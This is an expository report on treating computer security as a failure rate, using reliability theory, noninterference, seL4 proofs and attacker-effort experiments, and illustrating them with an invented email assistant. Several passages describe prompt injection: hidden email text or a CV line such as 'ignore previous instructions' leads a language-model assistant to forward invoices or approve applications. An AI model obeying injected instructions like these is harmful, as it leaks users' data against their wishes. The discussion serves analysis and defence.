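# Whether security can be a rate of failure instead of a yes-or-no property, and what assurance can then claim

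## What is being asked when we ask whether a system is secure

Computer security practitioners have usually asked a yes-or-no question: does a system enforce a set of rules? In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) suggested measuring security much as engineers measure the reliability of machines, for instance by how often breaches occur. That suggestion has a new use with language models, the programs behind chatbots, because a system built on one may resist an attack many times before the attack succeeds.

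A hypothetical company gives its staff an email assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches old messages, and drafts and sends replies. In some incoming emails, a hostile sender has added an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address. The assistant ignores the instruction in 999 of every 1,000 hostile emails and forwards the invoices in the other one. Is the assistant secure?

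Asked whether the system is secure, one person might say no, because it leaks invoices. Another might say it is secure enough for a firm that gets three hostile emails a year. A third might first want to know where the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from. These people need not disagree, because each understands the question differently.

### The terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes much of the guidance that American engineers follow, defines security in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) as freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. This sounds all-or-nothing, but NIST calls it an ideal and expects real systems to fall short of it. *Security in Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2015), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes security as minimising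 vulnerabilities, which already sounds like a matter of degree.

A security policy is a statement of what must never happen in a system, or of who may do what in it. For the assistant, one rule might be never to send a user's mail outside the company unless the user asked for it. An attacker, in NIST's sense, is someone who tries to cause behaviour that they have no authority to cause, even if somebody else has that authority. For example, forwarding the invoices is allowed if the user asks for it, but not if the request comes from the stranger who wrote the email.

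A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, described it as a fault inside the system that lets something outside do harm. It can exist for years without harming anyone. A breach is an event in which the system's behaviour departs from its security requirements. Littlewood and colleagues chose the word "requirements" over "policy" because a written policy can itself be wrong. Suppose the policy forbids forwarding mail but doesn't cover the address book, and a hostile email gets the assistant to replace the accountant's address with the attacker's. Everyone who saw this would call it a breach, even though the policy didn't forbid it.

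NIST defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved, and an assurance case as the structured argument, with its evidence, that supplies those grounds. The top-level claim in an assurance case is called the assurance claim. NIST defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the values of a well-defined property, and on the uncertainty about whether the values stay within those limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions. This definition is compatible with both sides of the dispute over whether security is a yes-or-no property or a rate of failure.

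Two kinds of claim have this form. A binary claim states that a security property holds, without exception, under stated assumptions, for example, "no email can make the assistant send mail that its user did not ask for." A rate-based claim states that breaches occur with at most a stated probability per unit of exposure, against stated attackers, for example, "the assistant obeys at most 1 in 1,000 of the hostile emails that attackers of this kind send." Both kinds of claim are either true or false, but a rate-based claim allows for some breaches.

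### Why a language model gives way only sometimes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves a random draw, called sampling, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

The differences grow when the model acts as an agent, working through a task by calling tools in a loop, for example to search the mail, open a message or write a file. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 515 pairs of a model and a task in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Because the model and task were the same within each pair, neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the mixed results. In the paper's explanation, sampling adds a little randomness at every decision, which can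 push a run off the path to a solution. These failures happened during ordinary work, without an attacker, but the same randomness can make an assistant obey a hostile email after ignoring an identical one.

The attack in the invented case is a prompt injection, in which a language model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them against its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat part of it as an instruction. David C explains that the model has no internal distinction between the two to enforce, because it only predicts the next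 token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority, or mark which passages are data, and both measures lower the chance that an attack succeeds. He thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever reduce that chance to zero.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) states that when developers train a model never to do something, the guarantee holds only with some probability, which depends on the model's inputs and the surrounding context.

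### Three things that "binary" can describe

People who call security binary may be talking about the property itself, what anyone knows about it, or the decision somebody has to make.

A security property is binary if it has no degrees. For example, either some email can make the invented assistant send mail against its user's wishes, or none can. In this case, such emails exist. The share of hostile emails that the assistant obeys is a different property, and it does have degrees, although whether the assistant obeys any single email is still a yes-or-no question. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) follows software reliability engineering in defining reliability as the probability of completing the next *n* tasks without a failure, where a stated specification determines whether each task fails. A rate therefore needs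 as precise a definition of breach as a binary claim does, because nobody can count the replies that broke the policy without being able to tell whether a given reply did.

Even if security is a yes-or-no property, what we know about it is seldom that definite. Herley (2016) pointed out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a thing is insecure, but no observation lets us declare an arbitrary system secure. For example, the claim that an assistant never obeys instructions in emails is false if it obeys one email, but is still unproven after it ignores a million. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science, in that security claims stand until someone finds a counterexample, and better claims then replace them. NIST allows for this uncertainty by classifying system states as secure, insecure or indeterminate,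 where indeterminate means that nobody knows whether the state is secure or insecure.

Even when security is a yes-or-no property, we can assign a probability to whether a system has it. Suppose the company also runs an old-fashioned mail server, and the server's code either contains a bug that lets outsiders read mail or does not. A reviewer who has read the code may be 95% sure there is no bug. The other 5% is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the bug exists, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the bug is there, an attacker who knows about it may get in every time.

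Someone must then make a yes-or-no decision. The company switches the assistant on or leaves it off, and a certifier issues the certificate or refuses it. NIST's concept of an "adequately secure" system also turns levels of security into a yes-or-no judgment. The system must meet minimum tolerable levels, below which it counts as insecure, and it must be as secure as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further improvement would take too much money or time, or reduce performance too much. A firm that accepts a failure rate of 1 in 100 will switch the assistant on, and a firm that insists on 1 in 10,000 will not, even if they agree on how often it fails.

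The same thing happens on a much smaller scale inside some proposed defences. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) concerns monitors that watch an agent's actions using some inputs that are only probable, such as a detector's estimate that a document contains personal data. The simple method is to treat a document as containing personal data whenever the estimate is above a chosen threshold. The paper finds that method fragile and instead has the monitor compute a cautious upper bound on the probability that the agent's whole course of action ends in an unsafe state. Both methods still end in a yes-or-no decision about whether the action goes ahead.

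A yes-or-no decision can therefore be based on a rate that describes the property or on a probability that describes what somebody knows about it, so the need for such a decision doesn't settle what kind of claim should support it.

### Chance, and uncertainty about the chance

The figure of 1 in 1,000 describes how often the assistant fails. This is different from how confident we are in that figure, but the two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as probabilities.

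Two companies run assistants of this kind. At the first, long experience has fixed the rate at 1 in 1,000. The second has just changed to a new model, and its owner thinks it equally likely that the new assistant never obeys a hostile email and that it obeys 1 in 500. Ask either owner about the next hostile email and the answer is the same, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach. Over the next thousand hostile emails their answers come apart. If each email succeeds or fails independently of the others, the first owner should expect at least one breach with probability

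1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%,

and the second with probability

½ × (1 − 0.998^1000) ≈ 43%.

From a single breach, the first owner would learn nothing about the rate, while the second would learn that it is 1 in 500, twice the earlier average.

The second owner's beliefs form a simple distribution over failure rates, with a weight on each of several possible values. Littlewood and colleagues saw the need for such a distribution in reliability theory, which they hoped to apply to security. In that theory's simplest model, failures arrive at random at a constant rate, and the mathematics of the waiting time is easy once the rate is known. But in practice the rate "is never known exactly", so a full statement must also describe what one believes about it. In the assurance claim "at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence", 1 in 1,000 is a bound on the assistant's failure rate, and 95% measures how strongly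 the evidence supports that bound.

Beliefs also depend on who holds them. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a system's owner may know it well but doesn't know which attacks will come, while an attacker chooses the attacks but doesn't know what they will do. The two need not arrive at the same probability, and the owner may not even notice some of the breaches. The paper therefore introduces a hypothetical all-knowing observer, who sees every breach, as a reference point for comparing these views.

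A 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile email works can have more than one source. Because of sampling, every hostile email may have that chance each time the assistant reads it, or 1 hostile email in 1,000 may work every time and the others never. Sending many different emails once each would give the same success rate on average in both cases. The difference matters to an attacker who can resend an email, because resending one that failed can succeed only in the first case.

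### An opponent with a purpose

Safety engineers have long put numbers on failure, and the definitions of safety and security don't prevent security engineers from doing the same. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability (roughly, no unauthorised disclosure, no unauthorised alteration, and service for those entitled to it). For both, they want a specification to state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for given kinds of fault and a given environment, though they add that there was not yet a consensus on how to measure either. NIST worded its definition of security to match a common definition of safety.

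The difference lies in the cause of the failure. The assistant may sometimes misread a harmless newsletter, take "forward this to a colleague" as an order and send the newsletter on. This is an accident, because people who write newsletters do not study the assistant to find phrases that confuse it, as the sender of a hostile email may. Littlewood and colleagues, comparing security with reliability, contrast "deliberately malign attackers" with "merely randomly perverse nature". Attackers learn, drop the approaches that fail and invent ones that the designers never imagined, so the mix of inputs never becomes stable, as it may for an ordinary machine. They may also bypass the machine by bribing an employee.

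A failure rate therefore always describes a system together with its surroundings. The invented 1 in 1,000 is a rate over some population of hostile emails, and the same assistant could have a different rate over emails from more patient or better informed senders. How far this undermines the idea of security as a rate is open to dispute, and Littlewood and colleagues were unsure that it was decisive. They observed that a new attack and a freak natural event look much alike to the system's owner, since both arrive as inputs that nobody had thought of.

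The question is whether a rate of failure can answer "is it secure?" or is only a precise way of answering no, and what someone who vouches for a system like the assistant can honestly claim. The report starts with the traditional answer and the assumptions it needs, followed by the definition of security as the probability of resisting a given amount of attack. Security engineers already accept probabilities in some places, and the report describes what that acceptance has required. It then covers the objection that an attacker will look for the rare failure and find it, how much a test can show about a small rate, and what designers gain by surrounding a fallible model with fixed rules. The last topics are what an assurance claim that states a rate must contain and how standards could accept it.

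## Security as a property that either holds or does not

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some would write their own programs, and one might be a spy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel of experts' requirements for such a machine. Before it went into service, someone had to demonstrate conclusively that a malicious user could not take control of it or reach data without authority, so a machine that usually kept spies out would not have qualified.

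Testing could not demonstrate that a system was secure. "Tiger teams", whose job was to break into computer systems, had succeeded in every attempt that the panel knew of. But Anderson thought that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because what a team finds depends on who is in it.

### The reference monitor

The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. When a program tries to read or write a file or run another program, the monitor looks up whether the program's user is allowed to do that. We can picture the rules as a table with a row for each user, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions in the cells.

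Anderson (1972) set three requirements for the monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch off the protection. It must check every access, because any program that can skip the check needs as much trust as the monitor itself. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which Anderson equates with being able to prove that it is correct.

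GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, did badly against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but to read or write a file the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off. So the hardware did not check every access. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Nor was it safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

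A monitor has to give the right answer every time. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore worry about using a language model as one, because it might correctly deny access 99% of the time and let attackers in the other 1%.

### Noninterference

A monitor can enforce its table perfectly and still let secrets out. Suppose a payroll clerk and a receptionist share a disk, and the table bars the receptionist from the clerk's files. If the clerk fills the disk, the receptionist gets a "disk full" error when trying to save a note, and so learns something about what the clerk did. A malicious program running in the clerk's account could use this to send secrets out, by filling the disk for a 1 and leaving space for a 0.

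Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a property called noninterference that rules this out. The clerk does not interfere with the receptionist if nothing the clerk does has any effect on what the receptionist sees. To make this exact, they treat the system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and may change state with each command. A history *w* is a list of commands, each with the name of the user who gave it. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, let see(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the history *w*, and let *w* − *G* be the same history with every command from the group *G* struck out. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if

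see(*w*, *u*) = see(*w* − *G*, *u*) for every possible history *w*.

The shared disk fails this test:

| History | What the receptionist sees |
|---|---|
| The clerk saves ten files, then the receptionist saves a note | "disk full" |
| The receptionist saves a note | "saved" |

If each user now has a separate half of the disk, with room for five files, no command from the clerk changes the receptionist's half. The receptionist's own commands change it in a way that depends only on what is already there. So after any number of commands, the receptionist's half and the replies the receptionist gets are the same with or without the clerk's commands. This argument covers infinitely many sequences of commands, including ones that nobody would think of trying.

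### Why one counterexample is enough

Because the definition covers every history, a single bad one makes the claim false, however many harmless ones there are. For the same reason, nobody has to guess which history an attacker will choose. If the claim is true, an attacker can't learn more by trying more histories.

The claim does need assumptions about what attackers can do. If the receptionist can walk over and read the clerk's screen, dividing the disk won't help. Goguen and Meseguer leave such routes out of their model, along with the problem of checking that users are who they claim to be. The binary claim has to assume that attackers can't see the screen, but it doesn't need an estimate of how often they will attack.

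The claim that no email can make the invented assistant send mail its user did not request has the same form. If that claim were true, it would stay true whatever attackers wrote, whereas the figure of 1 in 1,000 could change if they wrote better emails.

But full noninterference would be the wrong policy for the assistant. For example, when the user asks for a summary of a stranger's email, the email ought to affect what the user sees, so the company would have to state which effects it allows. Goguen and Meseguer treat defining the policy as a separate job, which begins with finding out what a system's users need. The purely mathematical part, proving that a model of the system satisfies the policy, comes last.

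### SQL injection and prompt injection

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts prompt injection with an older attack that engineers have learned to rule out. SQL is a language in which programs query databases. Suppose a web page looks up invoices by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a query:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of Smith turns this into

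`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x ends the name, and the database reads the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor gets everyone's invoices.

With a parameterised query, the program sends the query with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The placeholder can only hold a value, so the visitor's text is treated as an odd name that matches no customer. David C explains that the database engine can never interpret what the visitor types as an instruction. This claim covers every possible input, so it doesn't depend on knowing what attackers type. It does assume that the database engine works properly and that the programmers used parameterised queries everywhere, much as Anderson's monitor had to check every access. For years, many programmers did not use them everywhere. According to David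 C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Any markers a developer puts around the email are tokens too, so they only lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" isn't much more effective, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

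David C would rather compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program with special powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants organisations to manage prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every precaution. He thinks a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

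He bases this argument on how current models work and presents its conclusion as likely, not proven. The argument applies only to the model itself, so a program built around the model might still enforce a binary rule.

### A true theorem and a leaking processor

The best-supported binary claims come with a mathematical proof. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, give a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code satisfy a version of noninterference. At the time, the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, did not require a proof about the code itself, even at its strictest levels.

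Murray and colleagues built on an earlier proof that the kernel's C code does only what a simpler, abstract description of the kernel allows. That proof had taken about 25 person-years. They proved noninterference for the abstract description, then used the earlier proof to extend the result to the code. They estimate that this reduced the work by about a factor of ten.

The proof also assumes that every program running on the kernel is malicious and that all of them work together. These programs know the kernel's code and configuration, and they may run any instructions in any order. The theorem states that they still cannot learn the contents of a part of the system that the policy keeps secret from them, provided that the proof's assumptions hold and the information could only travel through channels that the model includes.

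The model leaves out fine-grained timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which several programs may share. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data and wait while another program runs. If what that program does next depends on a secret, the secret also affects which of the spy's data it pushes out of the cache. The spy then reads its data back and times each read. Slow reads show which data was pushed out, which gives the spy a clue to the secret.

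Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, described timing channels as a threat to cloud platforms, smartphones and web browsers, and found that the operating systems of the time could not prevent them. A processor can compute every result correctly and still leak information through timing, because the time it takes is not part of the result.

The leak doesn't contradict the theorem. As *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the seL4 verification doesn't model time, so it doesn't cover timing channels. In the disk example, see(*w*, *u*) included the replies that the receptionist received but not how long they took to arrive. If see(*w*, *u*) also included those times, a machine that passed the test might fail it.

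Murray and colleagues produced one of the strongest yes-or-no results in the field, but they treated the timing channels it doesn't cover as a matter of degree. They describe one such channel in their own system. The kernel gives each part of the system a fixed slice of time, but it can't always switch promptly while it is carrying out a program's request. A program that makes a request just before its slice ends can therefore delay the start of the next slice, and the length of the delay can carry a message. They knew of ways to close this channel but left it open, because the best choice between speed and leakage depends on where the kernel runs. For timing channels in general, they thought the most anyone could expect on ordinary modern hardware was to reduce leakage according to the risks of the particular deployment.

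Later work has tried to extend the proof to cover timing. Ge designed "time protection", which does for timing what an operating system already does for memory, and built it into an experimental seL4. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* argues that a proof is possible if the hardware meets certain conditions, and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out to build on the existing information-flow proofs. The work was still unfinished in November 2025, when *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) took up the problem of proving which memory addresses the C code uses.

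*Guarantees in Security* cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that even mathematical theorems evolve through counterexamples. The seL4 theorem is a good example. It remains true despite timing channels, but they showed that its definition of a leak was too narrow for people who care about every leak.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the other assumptions, including that the hardware works as the model predicts, that about 340 lines of assembly code (for the Arm version) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The kernel's developers see the list as an advantage, because anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This seems right, although the hardware assumption is much harder to check than 340 lines of assembly code, because nobody knows how to list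 every way a chip might leak information.

### What observation can and cannot refute

Measurement could show that a chip leaks but not that it doesn't. Herley, who described this asymmetry, also pointed out that nothing could refute a claim of insecurity, since years without a breach may only mean that the breach hasn't happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

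The same is true of any claim that a precaution is necessary. Refuting "you are not secure unless you do X" would require finding someone who is secure without doing X, and no observation can establish that anyone is secure. The list of precautions can therefore grow as new attacks appear, but no evidence can justify removing one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and strong random passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. Separate passwords are sufficient to stop a breach at one site from exposing the others, but that doesn't show they are necessary.

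Anderson's three requirements withstand the same criticism. Anderson wanted a small monitor because nobody would otherwise have a basis for certifying the system. This is a claim about what people can know, so a system with an enormous monitor that went decades without a breach through luck would not be a counterexample.

Herley also considers formal proofs, which assume that attackers can't do some things, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time, and can do others, such as obtain a file of scrambled passwords. If attackers can in fact solve the problem, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But if they could never have obtained the file, nothing will reveal that mistake, and the defender will keep maintaining unneeded protection. Herley doesn't consider this a defect in formal methods, since a proof that a design is sufficient can be very useful even if a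 simpler design would also have worked. He objects to anyone who wants a claim to be immune to contradiction and also to predict what will happen in the world.

The seL4 theorem is about a mathematical model, so no experiment can contradict it. The claim that a particular computer running seL4 does not leak secrets is empirical, and timing measurements might refute it. Herley's argument therefore applies to the step from the model to the machine, but not to the proof itself. The proof still helps greatly with that step because, for the channels in the model, it narrows what could be wrong to the assumptions.

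### A binary property and a probable belief

One view is that security is always a yes-or-no property, and that probabilities only describe our beliefs about it. Either some history gives away the clerk's secrets or none does. When a tiger team tries to break in and fails, our belief may change, but whether such a history exists does not.

Suppose we start out 50% sure that a system has no hole, and the team would find a hole 80% of the time if there was one. If the team finds nothing, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, raises our belief that there is no hole to

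0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

With a weaker team, which would find a hole only 20% of the time, the result is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

Anderson's objection to tiger teams fits this calculation, because the answer depends heavily on the quality of the team, which is hard to know.

A proof can support a much stronger belief. If the proof is correct, the property can fail only when at least one assumption is false. An engineer might estimate a 2% chance that the hardware differs from the model, a 1% chance of an error in the assembly code, and a 1% chance of an error in the start-up code. The chance that at least one of these assumptions is false is then at most 4%, so if the proof depends on no other assumptions, the engineer can be at least 96% sure that the property holds. This figure applies only to leaks through the channels in the model, and seL4's developers know that the model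 leaves some channels out.

This reading works well for a kernel that may have no holes, but it is much less useful for the email assistant. We know that the assistant obeys some hostile emails, so the probability that no email can make it misbehave is zero, and further testing won't change that. The probability is also zero for an assistant that obeys 1 hostile email in 10 and for one that obeys 1 in 10 million, so it doesn't help a company choose between them.

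## Security as the probability of resisting a given amount of attack

The measure that Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 1993 does help with that choice. It describes how much attack a system is likely to withstand, rather than whether a successful attack exists. After 1,000 hostile emails, an assistant that obeys 1 in 10 has almost certainly leaked something, while one that obeys 1 in 10 million has a 99.99% chance of having leaked nothing.

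Evaluators at the time mostly graded how a system was designed and built. The US government's Orange Book of 1985, for example, awarded levels for safeguards in design and development. Littlewood and colleagues thought such safeguards probably did some good, but nobody could know whether a system at a higher level was harder to break into in use. They wanted a measure of security in use and took one from reliability engineering.

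### From time to effort

In reliability theory, a program receives a stream of inputs, and a fault makes it fail on some of the possible ones. The translation into security goes term by term:

| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Breach |
| Operating environment | Attackers, together with ordinary users |
| Time to the next failure | Effort to the next breach |

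The last row was the most difficult. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, but that is no evidence of its resistance to attack. Even reliability engineers don't always measure failures over time. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, they may count failures per demand, because the number of emergencies is unrelated to how well the system works.

Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort. Effort can include money, hours, skill, experience and preparation that the defender never sees, such as practising on a different machine. A bribe also counts as effort, since a larger one is more likely to work even though it takes no longer to offer.

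### The security function

Let *E* be the total effort spent by the time the next breach occurs. Nobody knows *E* in advance, so we treat it as a random quantity. The security function is the probability that the system has not yet suffered a breach after attackers have spent effort *e*:

R(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*).

R(*e*) never rises as *e* grows. The probability of a breach by *e* is F(*e*) = 1 − R(*e*).

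For the email assistant, we can count effort in hostile emails. Suppose that each has the same probability *p* of succeeding, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The assistant resists one email with probability 1 − *p*, two with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So R(*k*) = (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability of at least one breach in *k* tries is

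1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000, this gives a 63% chance of a breach, as in the earlier example of the two owners. The chance is below 100% even though 1,000 emails produce one success on average, because some batches of 1,000 contain two or three successes and others contain none. The probability of a breach passes 50% at the 693rd email and reaches 95% at the 2,995th.

With the same assistant, the firm that gets three hostile emails a year has a 0.3% chance of a breach that year, while a firm that gets 3,000 has a 95% chance. To find a yearly risk, we need to know how the system responds to attackers' effort and how much effort they make in a year. Littlewood and colleagues separated the two and concentrated on the first, because it seemed more natural to treat resistance to a stated effort as a property of the system than to average over what attackers do.

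### When the rate changes

The hazard rate measures how dangerous the next bit of effort is to a system that has resisted so far. It is h(*e*) = f(*e*)/R(*e*), where f(*e*) is the rate at which F(*e*) grows. When we count effort in tries, the hazard rate is the chance that the next try succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. In the email example, it is 0.001 for every try.

If the hazard rate is a constant λ and effort is continuous, R(*e*) = exp(−λ*e*), the exponential curve that reliability engineers use for failures at random times. They have good reason to use it for ordinary programs, because the inputs do not tend to become more or less dangerous over time and are largely independent of one another. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this reasoning would apply to attackers.

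A sensible attacker starts with the attacks that seem most likely to work for the effort they take. If those fail, only worse ideas remain, so the hazard rate falls. But attackers also learn from their own and other people's failures, which pushes the rate up. The two effects might cancel out, leaving a nearly constant rate, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to tell whether they do without data.

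Their example of an attacker who never repeats a password guess shows the simplest kind of learning. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. After 900 failures, only 100 candidates remain, so the next guess has a 1 in 100 chance. If the first 999 guesses all fail, the last is certain to work.

R(*e*) might also level off above zero, so that even unlimited effort would leave some chance of no breach. Littlewood and colleagues thought that this could well describe what an attacker believes. Suppose an attacker thinks, like the second owner in the earlier example, that the assistant is equally likely to be immune and to obey 1 in 500 hostile emails. The attacker's security function is then

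R(*k*) = ½ + ½ × 0.998^*k*,

which never drops below ½. After 1,000 failures, Bayes' rule makes the attacker 88% sure that the assistant is immune, and the estimated chance for the next email has fallen from 0.1% to 0.02%. Nothing about the assistant has changed.

All three cases start from the same chance of success on the first try:

| Case | Breach by 1 try | By 500 tries | By 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
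| 1 in 1,000 every time | 0.1% | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 passwords, no repeats | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |
| Even odds of immunity or 1 in 500 | 0.1% | 32% | 43% |

A figure for a single try therefore leaves a great deal open about what a thousand tries would do.

### Whose probability it is

Littlewood and colleagues write separate security functions for an owner and an attacker because the two know different things. In the table above, the first row could be the owner's function and the last row the attacker's.

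An attacker also counts only their own effort, while the owner faces everyone's. If many attackers come one after another, each starting with their favourite methods and soon giving up, the owner may see successful attacks at a fairly steady rate even though each attacker's chance of success falls as they go on. A constant rate could then fit the owner's experience but not each attacker's.

The simplest formula for *n* attackers, who spend efforts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, is

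R(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) = exp(−λ(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)).

Only the total amount of attack matters here, so a thousand people who send one email each are as dangerous as one person who sends a thousand. Littlewood and colleagues called this assumption very naive. Attackers talk to one another, and many of them will think of the same things first. Littlewood and colleagues also asked, but did not answer, which way of dividing a fixed amount of effort among attackers an owner would least want.

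They acknowledged that nobody could yet use the theory to quantify the security of a particular system, and they advised starting with systems that needed only modest security, since only those would suffer enough breaches to study. They also simplified by ignoring what a breach is worth, although in practice one breach may matter far more than another. An attacker who has found a way in can often use it again with little effort, so breaches come in clusters. *E* therefore covers only the first breach through any particular vulnerability.

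### Students against workstations

Some of the same researchers tried to collect the missing data at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which final-year computer engineering students attacked a network of 22 Sun workstations and a shared file server while other people used the network for their normal work. The students had ordinary accounts and could physically reach the workstations but not the server. They had to work alone and report each attack before, during and after it, including the hours they had spent and what they thought they had gained. Everyone who followed the rules would receive a small payment, and the most successful attacker won a prize.

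The experiment ran for seven weeks in February and March 1993. Of the 22 students who came to the briefing, 13 sent in at least one report. Together they filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

About two thirds of the attacks used well-known methods. Nine students tried to take over a workstation by restarting it in a mode that gives full control to whoever is sitting at it. All nine succeeded, and seven went on to gain full control of the server. Six ran password-guessing programs, and four reported success. One student secretly recorded other people's keystrokes and collected 28 passwords, including the system administrator's. The administrator, whom the researchers had asked to behave as usual, noticed very little of this.

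There were therefore many breaches, but effort was very hard to measure. Many students left out their planning time, or worked on several attacks at once and couldn't divide the hours between them. One password-guessing program ran for about a day on all 22 machines, and there was no obvious way to add a day of machine time to an hour of a student's time. A student who downloaded such a program also benefited from its author's work. Some attacks, such as a booby-trapped command, lay dormant until another user set them off, so their success depended on how busy the network was.

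The students counted breaches differently. Some reported taking over a workstation and then the server as one breach, and others as two. Olovsson and colleagues therefore warned that the totals meant little by themselves. The pilot did not produce a security function. A few students also stopped once they controlled the server, disappointed that it had been so easy.

The restart attack still shows that R(*e*) can describe a system with a fixed flaw as well as one that fails at random. The machines responded the same way every time, but it was uncertain how much effort an attacker would need to find a method that was bound to work. Most of the students knew what to do and walked up to a workstation, but at least one had to search through manuals first and spent much longer. A language model can have both kinds of uncertainty, because attackers must search for good wording and the model may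 then respond differently to the same words.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, later used the Chalmers data to suggest that attackers go through three phases. They first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. Breaches should be rare in the first and last phases and much more common in the middle one. Jonsson and Olovsson attribute breaches in the learning phase mostly to luck.

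Within the standard phase, Jonsson and Olovsson found that the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the breach rate were constant. They concluded that the ordinary methods of reliability modelling might apply. A Chalmers doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), interpreted the statistical tests more cautiously, calling an exponential model for this phase "not improbable". That seems the safer reading, because a modest amount of data can fit many curves. The result also covers only one phase. Over all three, the rate would rise and then fall, and Littlewood and colleagues had warned that the real rate might neither rise steadily nor fall steadily.

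Instead of using volunteers, Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1996), in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*, drew a graph of how an attacker on a Unix system could use one set of privileges to gain another. They turned the graph into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current position, and built tools to do this automatically for systems in operation. Such a model covers every route in the graph, but someone must still supply a figure for each step's difficulty.

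### Counting tries

Tests of language models avoid much of this difficulty, because the tester defines what a try is and can count the tries. A developer might report that attacks breached 20% of targets within 10 tries. If we measure effort in tries, *E* is at most 10 for 20% of targets, so F(10) = 1 − R(10) = 0.2. A published curve of attack success against the number of tries therefore plots F, which is one minus the security function R.

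"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets breached at least once within *k* attempts, so we have to check which is meant. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 10 targets, and 50 attempts succeed against one target while none succeed against the rest. The success rate is 5% by attempts and 10% by targets.

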